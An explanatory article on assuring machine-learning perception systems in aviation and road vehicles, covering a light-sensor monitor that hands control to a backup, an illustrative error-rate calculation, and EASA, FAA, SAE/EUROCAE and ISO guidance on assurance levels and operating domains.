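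One remedy would be for a separate team, working to level A standards, to find the limit again. The team could use its own images and labels to measure how the finished network's error rate varies with calibrated light readings. It would not need to know how the developers trained the network, which could stay at level C. This would cost much more than programming a comparison with a fixed number. Fenn and colleagues note that current practice is based on the assumption that a monitor is much cheaper to develop than the function it guards, and they doubt that this will hold for machine learning.

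Designers can also add a margin to the limit. They will later be tempted to reduce it, because every extra lux keeps the network switched off for longer. Fenn and colleagues object to a car industry proposal to accept more uncertainty in a network's output when the situation appears low-risk. Airworthiness rules require margins because some adverse conditions are unforeseeable. Small reductions can also accumulate over the years until a system operates well outside its approved level of risk, a process known in aviation as "practical drift".

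The monitor's limits need to be checked again after any change to the network. Retraining can make a limit obsolete, as explained earlier, and a change of hardware might too. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects applicants to analyse the effect of any change to the computing platform that runs the network, because earlier approval does not carry over automatically.

The easiest claim to support is that the sensor is accurate. Calibration records, temperature and vibration tests, and the sensor's history in other products are familiar forms of evidence. But the tests usually involve a few new units in a laboratory, and the claim covers every unit in the fleet after years of use. Bloomfield and colleagues call this kind of step a substitution, in which engineers replace a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent one and must justify the equivalence. For a light sensor,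 the most likely objections are ageing, dirt and a mounting position where even an accurate reading is irrelevant to the camera's view. Periodic recalibration addresses ageing and regular inspection addresses dirt, but engineers have to test the mounting on the finished vehicle.

**The switch is timely.** Safety analysts search for software failures using guidewords, which Fenn and colleagues list as omission, commission, early, late and value. For the monitor's command to switch, omission means the command never arrives, and commission means it arrives in good light. An early command reduces availability somewhat, and a late one arrives after the network has become unreliable. A wrong value matters in systems with several backups, where the command might select the wrong one.

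Engineers can measure the response time of the whole chain, from the sensor to the backup taking control. They can also cut the sensor's wire, freeze its output or stop the monitor's processor during a test, and confirm that the backup takes over each time. The main doubt is whether the light outside the vehicle could fall faster than the maximum rate the limit allows for, because a route survey may have missed a place where it does.

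The backup used when the monitor rejects the camera needs the same level of assurance as the monitor, and it has to be safe in the conditions that trigger it. A landing aircraft can climb away without seeing the runway if it has enough fuel for another approach or a diversion. A car that stops in its lane on an unlit road may be in more danger than before, because drivers behind it also have trouble seeing in the dark.

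Fenn and colleagues point out that if a conventional backup could do everything the network does, designers might reasonably ask why they need the network. The collision-avoidance design uses networks because they need much less memory and power than a lookup table. A backup for a perception network will usually be safe because it attempts less. If the backup is a person, the claim also covers that person's training and the timing of the alert. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities in September 2026, warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations.

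Bloomfield and colleagues want engineers to combine their initial confidence with the remaining doubt about each claim, but acknowledge that nobody has settled how to calculate the result. Often, engineers address each defeater until they judge it no longer significant, and describe their confidence simply as "adequate".

### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows which of these claims matters most. All the figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that darkness occurs in 5% of cases, and that the network makes an error in one of every ten dark cases and one of every 10,000 light ones. Without a monitor, its overall error rate is

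0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.005095

or about 0.0051. Almost all of these errors happen in the dark. Now add a light sensor that misses darkness once in every 1,000 dark cases and otherwise hands control to the backup. The rate becomes

0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.0001

The monitor has removed 98% of the errors. Of the 100 that remain in every million cases, 95 happen in good light, where the sensor has no effect, and five happen because the sensor failed to detect darkness. A perfect sensor would therefore reduce the remaining errors by only 5%.

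The calculation assumes that the sensor's misses are independent of the network's errors, that the backup never makes an error, that the sensor never trips in good light, and that the limit correctly separates dark cases from light ones. The table shows the effect of changing some of the figures or assumptions.

| Change to the example | Errors per million cases |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 5,095 |
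| Monitor as described | 100 |
| Sensor misses darkness ten times less often | 95.5 |
| Sensor misses darkness ten times more often | 145 |
| Every sensor miss coincides with a network error | 145 |
| Backup makes an error once in every 500 uses | 200 |
| Limit set too low, so that 2% of all cases are dim ones that count as light, with an error rate of 1% | 298 |
| Network makes half as many errors in good light | 52.5 |

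*Illustrative figures. Each row below the second changes one part of the monitored system.*

Independence matters less here than might be expected, because the sensor misses darkness in only 50 of every million cases. Even if the network went wrong in all 50, the total would rise only to 145. This holds only if the sensor misses no more than one in 1,000 dark cases on the road. Dependence can do far more harm when the monitor often fails, as in the fog example in the previous section.

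The backup has a larger effect because it is in control about 5% of the time. If it erred once in every 100 uses, it would add roughly 500 errors per million and become the main source of danger. The misplaced limit is also worse than a poor sensor, because it lets the network operate in dim light that the monitor classifies as acceptable, and a more accurate sensor would not reveal the mistake.

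The sensor also takes less testing than the network. To show with 95% confidence that it misses darkness at most once in 1,000 times, engineers would need 2,995 independent trials without a miss. An automatic rig running one trial every ten seconds would finish in less than nine hours, although it would not reproduce years of dirt and ageing. To support the network's error rate in good light, engineers would need about 30,000 independent encounters without an error, each with a reliable record of what was in the scene.

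Even that would fall far short of aviation's strictest target, which is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours on large aeroplanes. Suppose an aircraft has one such encounter per flight hour and only one error in 1,000 leads to a catastrophe. An error rate of 0.0001 would then produce one catastrophe every ten million hours, 100 times the limit. To close the gap, engineers would have to improve the network in good light or catch its errors there by other means.

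### European guidance and rulemaking

EASA's second concept paper on machine learning, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), covers systems that assist a human or act under human oversight. EASA asks applicants to define the operational domain of the whole system, including weather and other environmental limits, and then to refine it into an ODD for the learned component. Where the acceptable range of one parameter depends on another, applicants should link the two ranges. For example, they could specify a higher minimum light level for a wet runway than for a dry one.

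Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, interpret the guidance as also requiring supervision of environmental conditions during flight. They add a check that those conditions match the training distribution, and list lighting, rain, snow and fog as possible ODD parameters. A separate environmental sensor is one way to supervise the light, but the requirement does not in itself call for a separate instrument, and a measurement taken from the camera might also work.

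The concept papers are guidance, but EASA can make their objectives binding on particular projects. Its special condition for small aeroplanes, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), requires applicants to show that they meet each applicable objective in the first concept paper. EASA issued the special condition after receiving proposals to build neural networks into aircraft systems for which the existing certification rules were inadequate.

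The 2024 paper does not cover "Level 3" systems, in which a human has little or no ability to override the automation. This excludes many uses for which a light monitor would be most valuable, such as a search drone that flies home by itself at dusk. EASA published a proposed third issue on 3 June 2026. According to the EASA (2026) announcement, the new issue extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations in which the human is remote or absent. The consultation closed on 12 August.

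Formal rules are at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, in 2026, would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. The September 2026 conference paper lists the first proposal among EASA's recent work, but not the second.

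### Whether regulators would accept a level A and level C split

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, report that EASA will at first reject applications with learned components at assurance level A or B. They add that EASA does not allow a lower assurance level for a network simply because it is part of a larger system.

This could rule out the arrangement that Fenn and colleagues examine. If a landing function needs level A and the monitor cannot lower the network's level, the network also needs level A, which EASA will not yet accept. But Bezzecchi and colleagues also write that engineers must treat the network with the "full rigor of its assigned level". That wording might still allow a conventional safety assessment to assign the network level C because of the monitor, as long as engineers then applied level C in full.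 It is unclear from their account which interpretation EASA would adopt, so a designer would have to ask before relying on the split.

The standard SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324 should eventually give engineers an agreed process for developing a network to level C. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have worked on it through a joint committee since 2019. According to the committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025), the first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled data before entering service and do not change afterwards. Engineers cannot use that issue if the hazard assessment calls for anything stricter than level C. The monitor would need no new process, because conventional hardware and software standards already cover a photodiode and a few lines of code.

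The standard is late. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was already worried that the standard might come too late to support its rulemaking.

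The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thinks the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. It wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs, and then to show that the deployed network meets them. This emphasis would help with a light limit, which is also a claim about how the finished network behaves, because a network can fail at 120 lux even if its development process was exemplary.

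For now, the FAA considers machine learning projects case by case. An early example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA and Collins agreed on the evidence needed to approve it at level D. Being a small part of a larger system did not reduce the assurance the network needed. The network only offers advice that a pilot can ignore, so the case is a weak precedent for a camera that guides a landing.

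### Standards for monitors and operating domains

ASTM F3269 deals more directly with the monitor. Its 2021 edition sets out a standard practice for keeping aircraft systems with complex functions within safe bounds through runtime assurance, which uses trusted monitors and backups. An environmental channel could be one of those monitors. The practice can guide the architecture, but it is too general to specify the light level at which a particular network starts to fail.

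For road vehicles, ISO 34503, published in 2023, gives a common way to describe the operational design domain (ODD) of an automated driving system. It groups conditions into scenery, environment and moving objects. The environment group includes weather, airborne particles and illumination. A manufacturer can use these categories to check for gaps in its own list of conditions, and a regulator can use them to compare vehicles. The manufacturer still has to measure how its network performs in each condition and choose the limits.
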